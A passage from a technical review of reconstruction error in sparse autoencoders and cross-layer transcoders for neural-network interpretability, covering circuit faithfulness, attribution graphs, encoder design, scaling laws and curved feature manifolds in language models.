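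However, the end-to-end autoencoder reconstructs the activations at layer 6 much less accurately than the ordinary one, and it also leaves the network's activations further from the originals at every later layer. The network makes similar predictions but may compute them differently. Braun and colleagues therefore added a third type of autoencoder, whose training also penalizes the squared distance from the original activations at every later layer. In the last layers, its errors are almost the same as the ordinary autoencoder's, and it still uses far fewer features.

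Lee and Heimersheim scaled the error vectors of ordinary and end-to-end autoencoders to different lengths and measured how much the network's output changed. For the ordinary autoencoders, the output changed about as much as it did for the random mixtures they tested. For the end-to-end ones, it changed very little until the error reached a length of around 50, and then changed sharply. The average distance between two activations at that layer is about 82, so these errors can be quite large before they change the output much. Lee and Heimersheim were surprised that pushing an activation along an end-to-end feature had no more effect than pushing it along an ordinary one.

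Reducing the error in the vector and reducing the error in behaviour are therefore different goals. An FVU of 0.3 does not mean that a description gets 30% of the network's behaviour wrong, and a description that predicts behaviour well may misdescribe the network's state. The purely end-to-end autoencoder resembles the kind of theory that Antony and Levine suspected Smolensky of defending, one that gets inputs and outputs roughly right but the steps between them wrong. Smolensky's claim was about those steps, so settling it requires following features from one layer to the next, which the substitution test at a single layer does not do.

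### Errors as parts of a circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced how the small language model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They trained autoencoders for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs at every layer. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Since the features and the error add up exactly to the activation, the researchers could treat the network as a graph with a node for each feature and an error node for each activation.

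They used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and scored the model's preference as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in this score when the model runs on "The teacher" but the node is given the value it has for "The teachers". If the preference moves towards "are", the node carries information about grammatical number. To save time, they estimated most of these effects from gradients. The nodes with the largest effects form a circuit $C$.

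A circuit should be able to do the job without the rest of the network. To test this, they set every node outside the circuit to its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit working normally, $m(M)$ the score of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with every node at its average. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough for most of the model's performance. With single units in place of features, it took about 1,500 to explain half.

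But that count overstates the features' importance, because an error node is a whole vector and can contain far more than one unit does. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the model's performance dropped severely. Removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. When they instead kept every error node and removed only a few features from the circuit, the model could no longer do the task. Agreement in Pythia-70M thus requires both features that people can interpret and errors that nobody has interpreted.

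A later project with Gemma 2 2B, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, suggests what some of these errors contain. It tested the model on sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which need a plural verb next. Removing the residual-stream error nodes again destroyed performance, but restoring a small group of features in the later middle layers to their normal values repaired it completely. So in this task the errors matter because of their effect on those features. The most important error node, at layer 17, acted directly on a feature at layer 18 that stands for a plural subject.

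One explanation is that the model is still assembling the information at layer 17, in a form that layer's dictionary doesn't capture but the next layer's does. Part of the error would then represent an ordinary grammatical property. The researchers call their results preliminary and did not test this explanation directly.

They also found that average faithfulness can overstate how well a circuit works. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes averaged 0.83 over all the sentences, but some of its scores were extremely high because the full model rated the two verbs almost equally, which makes the denominator of the faithfulness score tiny. On sentences where the model was confident, the average fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

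### Replacing every MLP layer

An autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. To describe the computation, researchers use a transcoder, which has a similar structure but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoder can then replace the layer.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a version at Anthropic in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{j}$ is the list of feature strengths at layer $j$, the predicted MLP output at layer $l$ is

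$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{j \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,j \to l}\, a^{j}$$

Replacing every MLP output with the predictions of a cross-layer transcoder gives a "replacement model", in which only the attention layers work as before.

Running a replacement model built from transcoders is a much harder test than replacing one activation, and it is closer to what Smolensky had in mind, because each state has to follow from features at earlier layers. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer language model had 10 million features, and its replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original for 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude predictions that almost any model would get right.

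The transcoder's reconstruction error was only about 11.5% on average, with 88 active features per token. Errors of that size still changed half of the answers because they build up across the model's 17 MLP layers. If each layer had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, the chance of it staying the same through all 17 would be $0.96^{17}$, or about 50%. The calculation is only a rough picture, because real errors aren't independent. Errors in the first layers also give the later parts of the transcoder inputs unlike any in their training data.

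Error also builds up in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) studies transformers that use one token for each patch of a picture and an extra token that summarizes the picture. Replacing every MLP layer for the summary token alone left accuracy essentially unchanged, as did replacing only the last two layers for all tokens. Replacing every layer for all tokens clearly lowered accuracy.

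The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still puts agreement for a full replacement model at about 50%. Much higher figures come from narrower tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the tasks under study. That figure is not comparable with one from a varied sample of text that excludes confident predictions.

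### How much of the explanation starts in the errors?

Because the replacement model is so often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues use a corrected version to study individual prompts. They run the original model on a prompt and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalization steps, and the transcoder's error at every layer and token. In the corrected version, they hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values and add each error back in. The corrected version then matches the original model exactly on that prompt.

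The match holds by construction, just as adding $\text{error}(x)$ to $\text{SAE}(x)$ always gives $x$. It also holds only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, because another prompt would have different errors. We therefore can't judge how good the features are from the exact match. For that, we need to know how much the network's behaviour depends on the added errors.

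Ameisen and colleagues draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly each node affects another. An error node has edges going out but none coming in, because nothing in the graph accounts for it. They compute two scores:

- **Completeness** is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of errors.
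- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt without arriving at an error.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from features and 20% from an error, and those features get 80% of their input from the prompt and 20% from errors. Completeness is 0.8, because 80% of each node's input is accounted for. Replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and every extra step would lower it. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so about 39% of the influence on the output began in error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. The average path from prompt to output tends to be longer with separate transcoders, which leaves more places for errors to enter.

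In some graphs, the error obscures far more of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled and misspelled words, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal, but the researchers could not trace what activated them.

A newer training method reduces the errors somewhat. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Cross-Layer TopK*) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method fixes the total number of active features per token at 360, and training determines how they are divided among the layers. The table compares this method with two alternatives.

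| Method | Active features per token | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.322 |
| TopK, 10 features in every layer | 360 | 0.276 |
| TopK, 360 features shared among layers | 360 | 0.271 |

The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. With 10 features in every layer, the FVU was between 0.05 and 0.12 in the first few layers, above 0.40 in layers 15 to 19, and below 0.04 in the last layer. The shared version moved features to the middle layers and lowered the FVU there by about 0.015, but made reconstructions slightly worse in the last nine layers.

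Zhuo and colleagues report that the better reconstructions carry over to attribution graphs, with higher scores for both completeness and replacement.

Even so, reconstruction may again be the wrong training goal. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder approximates each MLP output from how well the whole replacement model matches the original's predictions, and reports cases where the two diverge. Its remedy, similar to end-to-end training, is to add a term to the training objective for the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

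### Does the replacement compute in the same way?

The corrected replacement could produce the same output as the original model through a different process. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same change in both, such as switching off a feature, and comparing the effects.

One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the squared difference between them was already about 40% of the size of the effect. The disagreement grew much larger over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries had smaller reconstruction errors but did no better on this test, and in some respects did worse. The graphs were more reliable for identifying which features influence which others. When the team ranked pairs of features by influence in the graph and by the measured effect of switching one feature off,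 the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the steps of a computation. Suppose a network computes B from A and then C from B. A transcoder whose features can write to any later layer could compute both B and C directly from A, giving the right values at every layer but hiding C's dependence on B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network that computes logical functions by known steps, and finds that common sparsity penalties encourage the shortcut because it needs fewer active features. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example on a prompt about Copenhagen. With separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appear to reinforce each other over several layers, but this does not appear in the cross-layer version.

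In Smolensky's terms, a transcoder like this would describe the states precisely but get the laws that connect them wrong. Reconstruction error can't reveal this mistake, because it measures only how closely the states match.

The error doesn't cover attention either. The graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why, because the attention patterns are copied from the original model. Shi and colleagues list this as a limit of the method. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate it with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph shows that Claude answered "B" because a feature was active on option B, which was 1945. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, and no error node represents that missing step.

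## How much of the error comes from the autoencoder and not from the network?

Nobody can yet say what share of the reconstruction error comes from the autoencoder, but it could be large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial vectors that were exact sums of a few known features, so a perfect sparse description existed. Three of the four designs they tried still left about a third of the variance unexplained. The public autoencoders for Gemma and Qwen leave about as much unexplained, or less, so leaving 30% of the variance unexplained doesn't by itself show that a network contains anything other than sparse features.

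### How an autoencoder can cause error

The encoder can pick the wrong features, because it computes each feature's score without regard to the others. Suppose a dictionary contains three vectors of length 1:

- A = (1, 0, 0)
- B = (0, 1, 0)
- C = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3)

The activation is (3, 2, 0), which is exactly 3A + 2B. If the encoder scores each vector by its inner product with the activation, A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 3.33, because C overlaps with both A and B. With $k = 2$, the encoder keeps C and A. The closest combination of C and A is (3, 1.6, 0.8), which misses about 6% of the activation's squared length. Trained encoders learn scoring weights that differ from the dictionary vectors, which prevents some of these mistakes but not all.

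A sparsity penalty can also shrink the strengths. Take a single feature whose vector has length 1 and whose true strength is $w$. With an L1 penalty, training looks for the strength $z$ that minimizes

$$(w - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

and the answer is $z = w - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strength of 2 becomes 1.8, and a strength of 0.15 disappears.

Shrinkage probably explains little of the error in newer dictionaries. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions were 10% shorter than the activations. If that were the only difference, the error would be 1% of the activation's squared length (0.1 × 0.1). The shortfall may not be shrinkage, because a best-fitting reconstruction is perpendicular to its error and so, by Pythagoras' theorem, is shorter than the activation whenever it leaves something out. An autoencoder that set every strength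 perfectly but missed 19% of the squared length would also produce reconstructions 10% too short, since 0.9² = 0.81.

Incomplete training may also cause some of the error. One of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had an FVU of 0.20 after 5% of its training, 0.18 after 10% and 0.14 after all 500 million tokens. The last 90% of training lowered the FVU by only about 0.04, so training for longer would probably help only a little. Incomplete training matters more for short runs, such as Claflin's 5 million tokens. Training can also settle on a poor solution, which more of the same training may not improve.

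Finally, *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every autoencoder design has built-in assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active wherever a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network represents temperature along a single direction, with cold at 1, warm at 2 and hot at 3. A feature that is active above 1.5 responds to both warm and hot. No single threshold picks out warm alone, meaning that warm is not linearly separable from the other two.

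TopK features compete with one another, which allows more flexible boundaries, but TopK uses the same number of features for every activation. Concepts may need different numbers of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions, whereas the truth of a statement may take only one. A fixed $k$ can therefore be too large for some concepts and too small for others.

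Only one of these two mismatches necessarily adds to the error. When $k$ is too small, the reconstruction leaves out part of the activation. But a single feature of varying strength could reconstruct cold, warm and hot perfectly, even though no feature means "warm".

### A better search through the same dictionary

To find out how much of the error the encoder causes, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit. At each step, this method adds the feature that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, then adjusts the strengths of the chosen features. They applied it to Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B that use about 60 features per token. For each activation, they allowed it the same number of features as the original encoder had used.

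The better search, gradient pursuit, cut the total FVU by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Most of the error remains whether those figures are relative reductions, which would lower an FVU of 0.31 to about 0.30, or percentage points, which would lower it to about 0.27. Engels and colleagues suggest that gradient pursuit mainly corrects easy errors such as shrinkage, which would explain why the nonlinear error hardly changed.

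The result makes it unlikely that badly set strengths cause most of the error. It is weaker evidence about badly chosen features, because gradient pursuit can choose badly too. In the example with A, B and C, it would start with C, which has the highest score. Subtracting 3.33C leaves about (0.78, −0.22, −1.11), and A is the best match for that remainder. Gradient pursuit would therefore choose the same wrong pair as the original encoder, but with better strengths. To be sure of finding the best 60 features out of 16,384, one would have to consider about $10^{171}$ combinations.

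The test also can't detect a bad dictionary. The dictionary and the original encoder were trained together, so the dictionary's vectors may suit a simple encoder. Training a dictionary with a better encoder might produce different vectors and a lower error.

### Designs with different assumptions

If a new autoencoder design has a lower error than an old one on the same activations, with the same number of active features, then the old design's extra error came from the autoencoder, because the network hasn't changed.

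Hindupur and colleagues built an autoencoder called SpaDE for concepts that are not linearly separable or that differ in dimension. It gives each feature a prototype, a point in the space of activations, and scores the feature by how close the activation is to that point:

$$s_i = -\lambda \|x - w_i\|^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the prototype and $\lambda$ is a learned constant. A function called sparsemax then shifts all the scores by the same amount and sets any that are still negative to zero. The shift is chosen so that the remaining scores add up to 1. For example, scores of −0.2, −0.4 and −1.5 become strengths of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The number of features with nonzero strength can vary from one activation to the next.

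Since the strengths in SpaDE add up to 1, its decoder takes a weighted average of dictionary vectors. So SpaDE describes an activation as lying near certain typical cases, while an ordinary autoencoder describes it as a sum of concepts in different amounts.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the designs on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored features with F1, which is 1 if a feature is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 for a linearly separable concept but never more than 0.5 for one that wasn't. SpaDE reached 1 for both.

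Another test used five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of that cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. To do that well on all five, TopK would need more than 126 features for every point. An autoencoder that used one feature per dimension of each cluster would average about 48. SpaDE came close to this pattern at one setting, and ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE all kept their error below 20% on nearly every cluster. Much of TopK's error on data like these therefore comes from its fixed $k$.

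It's unclear how much of this carries over to large language models, because the real networks in the study were an image model and a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar. In the transformer, TopK needed different values of $k$ to bring the error below 5% for different parts of speech, which suggests that real networks also represent concepts of different dimension. But SpaDE's clearest advantage was in F1, not in error at equal sparsity. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the work, argues that the usual plots of error against sparsity can't show which concepts a design can find.

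*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) changes a different assumption. An ordinary dictionary is a flat list, in which "dog" and "corgi" are unconnected entries. In the hierarchical autoencoder, each general feature has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when that feature is active and adds at most one feature that is more specific. The vector for "corgi" is then the vector for "dog" plus a correction from the small autoencoder.

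A sparse autoencoder with 16 or 64 specific features under each general feature was trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with 32 general features active at a time. Across a range of dictionary sizes, it had a lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and a lower downstream loss than ordinary TopK autoencoders with 32 active features.

The comparison isn't at equal sparsity, however, because each general feature can add a specific one, so up to 64 features can be active instead of 32. More active features reduce the error under any design. In the Qwen dictionaries, going from 50 to 100 active features lowered the FVU by 0.03 to 0.05. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra features rather than the hierarchy.

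The hierarchy seems to reduce arbitrary distinctions. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest features on the last token of an English sentence with those for its French translation. The two sets differed by an average of 9.8 features out of a possible 16 with the ordinary autoencoder, and 8.4 with the hierarchical one. They say their reconstruction is still far from perfect, and that they don't know whether the remaining error reflects a basic limit of dictionary learning.

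### Data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data with 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, each with a random direction. On average, 20 features were active at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 vectors and a target of 20 active features, so both numbers matched the data.

When all the features were equally common, three designs had an FVU of about 0.33 and learned almost none of the true directions. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 out of 3,200. (BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch of activations, which fixes the average number of features per activation but lets the number vary.) Plain TopK matched 99.9%, so the true directions could be learned, but the other designs had learned something else. In Shi and colleagues' more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, TopK matched only 43% of the directions,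 and all four designs had an FVU of about 0.29.

This error comes entirely from the autoencoders, but the test may be harder than reconstructing a real network's activations. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.1 in size. With 20 features active at strength 1, their overlaps change the score of an inactive feature by about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1$, or 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then score above 1 by chance, and 1 is the average score of the active features. An encoder that computes a single weighted sum per feature will make mistakes under those conditions, even with a perfect dictionary.

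Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so it would need about 700 equally strong features active at once to be as crowded. Its public dictionaries use around 60 at once, but nobody knows how many the network itself uses. If the true number is in the hundreds, a large error at 60 features is no surprise.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data that look more like real activations. The data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general feature is. Real dictionaries probably have fewer vectors than the network has features, so the recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 vectors, which makes some error unavoidable.

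*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes, for comparison, an ideal autoencoder that contains the first 4,096 true directions and gives their exact strengths. Its reconstruction error comes entirely from leaving out the other 12,288.

On these data, a lower error didn't mean better features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested an autoencoder that chooses its features by matching pursuit, a step-by-step search similar to gradient pursuit, during training as well as afterwards. It reconstructed the data well by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions instead of learning the true directions. The Matryoshka design, which must also reconstruct activations from just the first part of its dictionary, learned the true features best but reconstructed poorly. So when a new design lowers the error, we can conclude that the old one could have done better at reconstruction,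 but not that the new one has found more of the network's concepts.

Board games can be used to test autoencoders on networks that have learned something, because the true properties of a position are known, such as whether there is a knight on a particular square. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of this kind by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from one with random weights. The study measured how many of the true properties the autoencoders learned, not how much reconstruction error they left.

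A transformer compiled from an explicit program, like those that Smolensky and colleagues built, would allow a more direct test, because its designers know what every unit contributes. If each activation combined only a few known parts, and the autoencoder could use at least that many features, a perfect dictionary would reconstruct every activation exactly. Any error we measured would then come from the autoencoder.

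### Random dictionaries and random networks

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with ones that can learn very little, using real activations from Gemma 2 2B. They limited what the second group could learn by keeping parts of each autoencoder at their random starting values. All were BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 vectors and 160 features per token.

| What stayed random | FVU, layer 12 | FVU, layer 19 |
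|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.148 | 0.113 |
| Dictionary vectors, free to turn up to 37 degrees | 0.215 | 0.188 |
| Dictionary vectors, fixed, but drawn to vary as activations do | 0.430 | 0.445 |
| Dictionary vectors, fixed, in completely random directions | 0.570 | 0.596 |
| Encoder | 0.525 | 0.438 |

A dictionary of random directions explains 43% of the variance at layer 12. So part of the variance that any large dictionary explains has nothing to do with the network's own features.

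The vectors that could turn by up to 37 degrees left only somewhat more error than ordinarily trained ones. Their features also had nearly as high automated interpretability scores, at 0.88 compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual measures don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

They treat these vectors as nearly random, but a vector that has turned 37 degrees can be 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned direction. With 160 of them active at once, the learned parts can add up while the random parts largely cancel out. The error also depends heavily on how far the vectors can turn. The FVU at layer 12 rose to 0.309 when they could turn by only 18 degrees, and to 0.570 when they couldn't turn at all. So learning does matter, and reconstruction error separated trained from restricted autoencoders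 more reliably than the other measures did. The difference in reconstruction error was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons, compared with 21 for detecting concepts with a single feature and 20 for editing facts.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active features on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the reconstruction measures and interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random networks, so an untrained network can leave about as much reconstruction error as a trained one.

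The explanation may be that the input text is already sparse, since each token has its own vector. A random layer can preserve this sparsity, because multiplying a sum of a few directions by any weight matrix gives another sum of a few directions. Nonlinear steps complicate this, but in small experiments, random networks that included them seemed to preserve sparsity and sometimes increase it. As a check, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, which removes the regularity from the input. The autoencoders then often reconstructed the activations much worse.

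In the random networks, most features responded to only one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract meanings. The errors may also differ in content, even when they are equal in size, because only a trained network's error might contain concepts that the network has learned.

### Do separate training runs agree?

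Training an autoencoder begins with random numbers, which depend on a value called the seed. If different seeds led to different dictionaries, what ended up in the error would depend partly on chance.

The size of the error hardly depends on the random seed. In three runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues found an average explained variance of 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. But this doesn't show that the runs found the same features. Explained variance was also nearly the same across runs with fixed, completely random dictionaries (43.0%, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero), even though random dictionaries from different seeds share practically no vectors.

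Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states its finding, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Hindupur and colleagues mention one possible reason, that the learned vectors may point in directions with few real activations, so the data do little to constrain them. SpaDE's training penalizes the distance between an activation and the prototypes in use, partly to prevent this.

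Disagreement between runs would also mean that some of the error depends on the autoencoder's training run. If one dictionary has a vector for a concept and another trained on the same data lacks it, the concept adds to the second dictionary's error only because of chance differences between the runs.

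## Could a larger dictionary remove the error?

A larger dictionary removes some of the error, but nobody knows how much it could remove. The trends researchers have fitted level off well above zero, while a mathematical argument shows that a wide enough dictionary can make the error as small as we like. These can both be right, because the dictionary would need to be far wider than anyone could train.

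### The scaling law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many widths and sparsities on one layer of GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their errors:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

As before, $n$ is the width and $k$ the number of active features, and $L$ is essentially the FVU. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second term is the floor, the error that remains in the formula however wide the dictionary. The fitted constants give

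$$A(k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

At $k = 50$, $\ln k$ is 3.91, so $\alpha$ is 0.017 + 0.164 = 0.181 and the floor is $e^{-1.65}$, or 0.19. To halve the first term, the dictionary has to be $2^{1/0.181}$, or about 46, times wider. The published constants are rounded, and that alone means the factor could be between about 43 and 48. The table gives the same quantities for other values of $k$, along with the formula's predicted error for 16 million features, the width of the largest dictionary Gao and colleagues trained.

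| Active features ($k$) | $\alpha$ | Widening that halves the first term | Floor | Error at 16 million features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 440 times | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 46 times | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 27 times | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 18 times | 0.17 | 0.22 |

With 50 active features and a dictionary of 16 million, about 70% of the error is a floor that would remain however large the dictionary became. Bringing the error within 0.01 of that floor would take a dictionary of about 2 trillion features. Increasing the number of active features, $k$, lowers the floor, but each doubling removes only about 6% of it, so halving the floor would take some 3,500 times as many active features. The formula wouldn't hold for such a large $k$, because Gao and colleagues fitted it only for values well below the number of dimensions.

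The computation needed for training also grows faster than the dictionary's width. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of text needed to finish training grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$. A dictionary 46 times wider would therefore need about 12 times as much text, and since the encoder also does 46 times as much work on each token, the total computation would rise about 550-fold. Many of the new features may also never be used. Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features in which only 12 million were still active. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of inactive features to 7% in their largest dictionary, but in tests without their countermeasures, up to 90% became inactive.

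Larger language models need wider dictionaries than smaller ones to reach the same error at the same sparsity, and their error falls more slowly as the dictionary widens.

All this depends on the error having a floor, which nobody has observed. Gao and colleagues were unsure at first whether to expect one, but included it because it made their formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a wider autoencoder barely helps to reconstruct. However, a very slow decline in error could look like a floor over the range of widths they tested.

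### What "in principle" could mean

Whether a larger dictionary could remove the error in principle depends on how accurate the reconstruction must be and how many features it may use.

A sparse autoencoder cannot exactly reconstruct most continuous sets of activations, however large its dictionary. With one active feature, every reconstruction lies on one of $n$ rays, one for each feature in the dictionary. With two, it lies on one of a finite number of flat wedges. Each selection of $k$ features can produce only points on a flat piece of at most $k$ dimensions. There are about $10^{296}$ ways to choose 50 features from 16 million, but any finite number of flat 50-dimensional pieces has zero volume in a space of more than 50 dimensions. If the activations fill a region with more than $k$ dimensions, almost all of them lie outside these pieces. The same is true if they lie on a curved surface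 that bends out of every flat $k$-dimensional piece.

A real network has only finitely many possible activations, since it takes in texts of limited length made from a fixed set of tokens. A dictionary with one vector for each possible activation would be exact even with $k = 1$. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ texts of ten tokens, so such a dictionary would be too large to build.

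A large enough dictionary can always give a very close reconstruction if the activations have a maximum length. Suppose the constant $b$ is zero and the nearest dictionary vector makes an angle $\theta$ with the activation. At the best strength, that vector alone leaves a fraction $\sin^2\theta$ of the activation's squared length unexplained. For this fraction to be at most 10%, the vector must lie within about 18 degrees of the activation. We can always add vectors until every direction has one that close, but in a space of $d$ dimensions this takes at least $10^{(d-1)/2}$ of them. That is 10 vectors for 3 dimensions, 10 billion for 21, and more than $10^{1791}$ for the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B.

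Real activations don't point in every direction, which greatly reduces the number of vectors needed to cover them. Combining 50 features instead of using one at a time also reduces it greatly. But the number still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the activations vary.

Gao and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, observing that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one feature at a time, but would have no structure and be of no interest. But their formula never gives an error below 0.19 at $k = 50$, so it can't be true of the best possible dictionaries at every width. The floor is better understood as describing dictionaries of roughly the sizes people can train.

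We could also raise $k$ instead of $n$. For Gemma 2 9B, 7,168 vectors (two opposite ones for each dimension) would reconstruct every activation exactly, with at most 3,584 active at a time. The list of their strengths would be as long as the activation and no easier to understand. Features can get worse even before $k$ reaches the number of dimensions. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that their dictionaries with 512 active features did worse on two of the measures they use to judge features. Many features at that setting are active on a large share of tokens.

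### Points on a circle

A circle shows the difference between adding vectors and using more of them at once. Suppose the activations are points on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has $N$ evenly spaced vectors of length 1. With one active feature, a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest vector has a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. Since $\varphi$ is never more than $\pi/N$, the average over the circle is

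$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/N)}{2\pi/N}\right) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3N^2} \approx \frac{3.3}{N^2}$$

The points have mean zero and variance 1, so this is also the FVU. It is 18% for 4 vectors, 2.3% for 12 and 0.02% for 120. Adding vectors can make the error as small as we like, but never zero.

With two active features, three vectors are enough to remove the error. If they point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, every point on the circle lies between two of them. For instance, the point at 30 degrees is 1.15 times the first vector plus 0.58 times the second. This works because the circle lies in a plane, and the three vectors, used two at a time, can reach every point in that plane.

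Autoencoders with an L1 penalty may still learn more vectors, because the penalty grows with the sum of the strengths. The strengths 1.15 and 0.58 add up to 1.73, but with 24 evenly spaced vectors, every point lies close to one of them and the sum is never more than 1.01. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders on points like these, with widths including 4, 8 and 24 features. The total training loss kept falling slightly as each feature covered a smaller arc, and dozens of features could be added to the circle before the loss stopped improving.

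The circle also suggests why separate training runs might learn different features. Turning all 12 vectors by 15 degrees gives a dictionary that reconstructs the circle just as well but shares no vector with the original.

Covering a set with single vectors quickly gets harder as the set's dimension increases. If $n$ points are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional region, the distance between neighbors is roughly proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, so the squared error falls as $n^{-2/d}$. Halving the squared error therefore takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many points. This factor is about 1.4 for a curve, 32 for 10 dimensions, and about 1,000 for 20.

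### Curved features in a language model

Curves like this do occur in language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, wrote sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a day, a year, a temperature or a color, and looked at the activations in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week formed a ring, which earlier researchers had also found. Colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Researchers call such a smooth, low-dimensional set a feature manifold. (Bhalla and colleagues admit that the mathematical term is partly a convention and partly a hope.)

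The shapes also affect the model's output. Gradually moving an activation from the center of the "Wednesday" cluster to the center of the "Thursday" cluster changed the model's output probabilities smoothly. A dictionary with a vector for each day has no single feature for the positions in between, although it may reach them by combining the vectors for two days.

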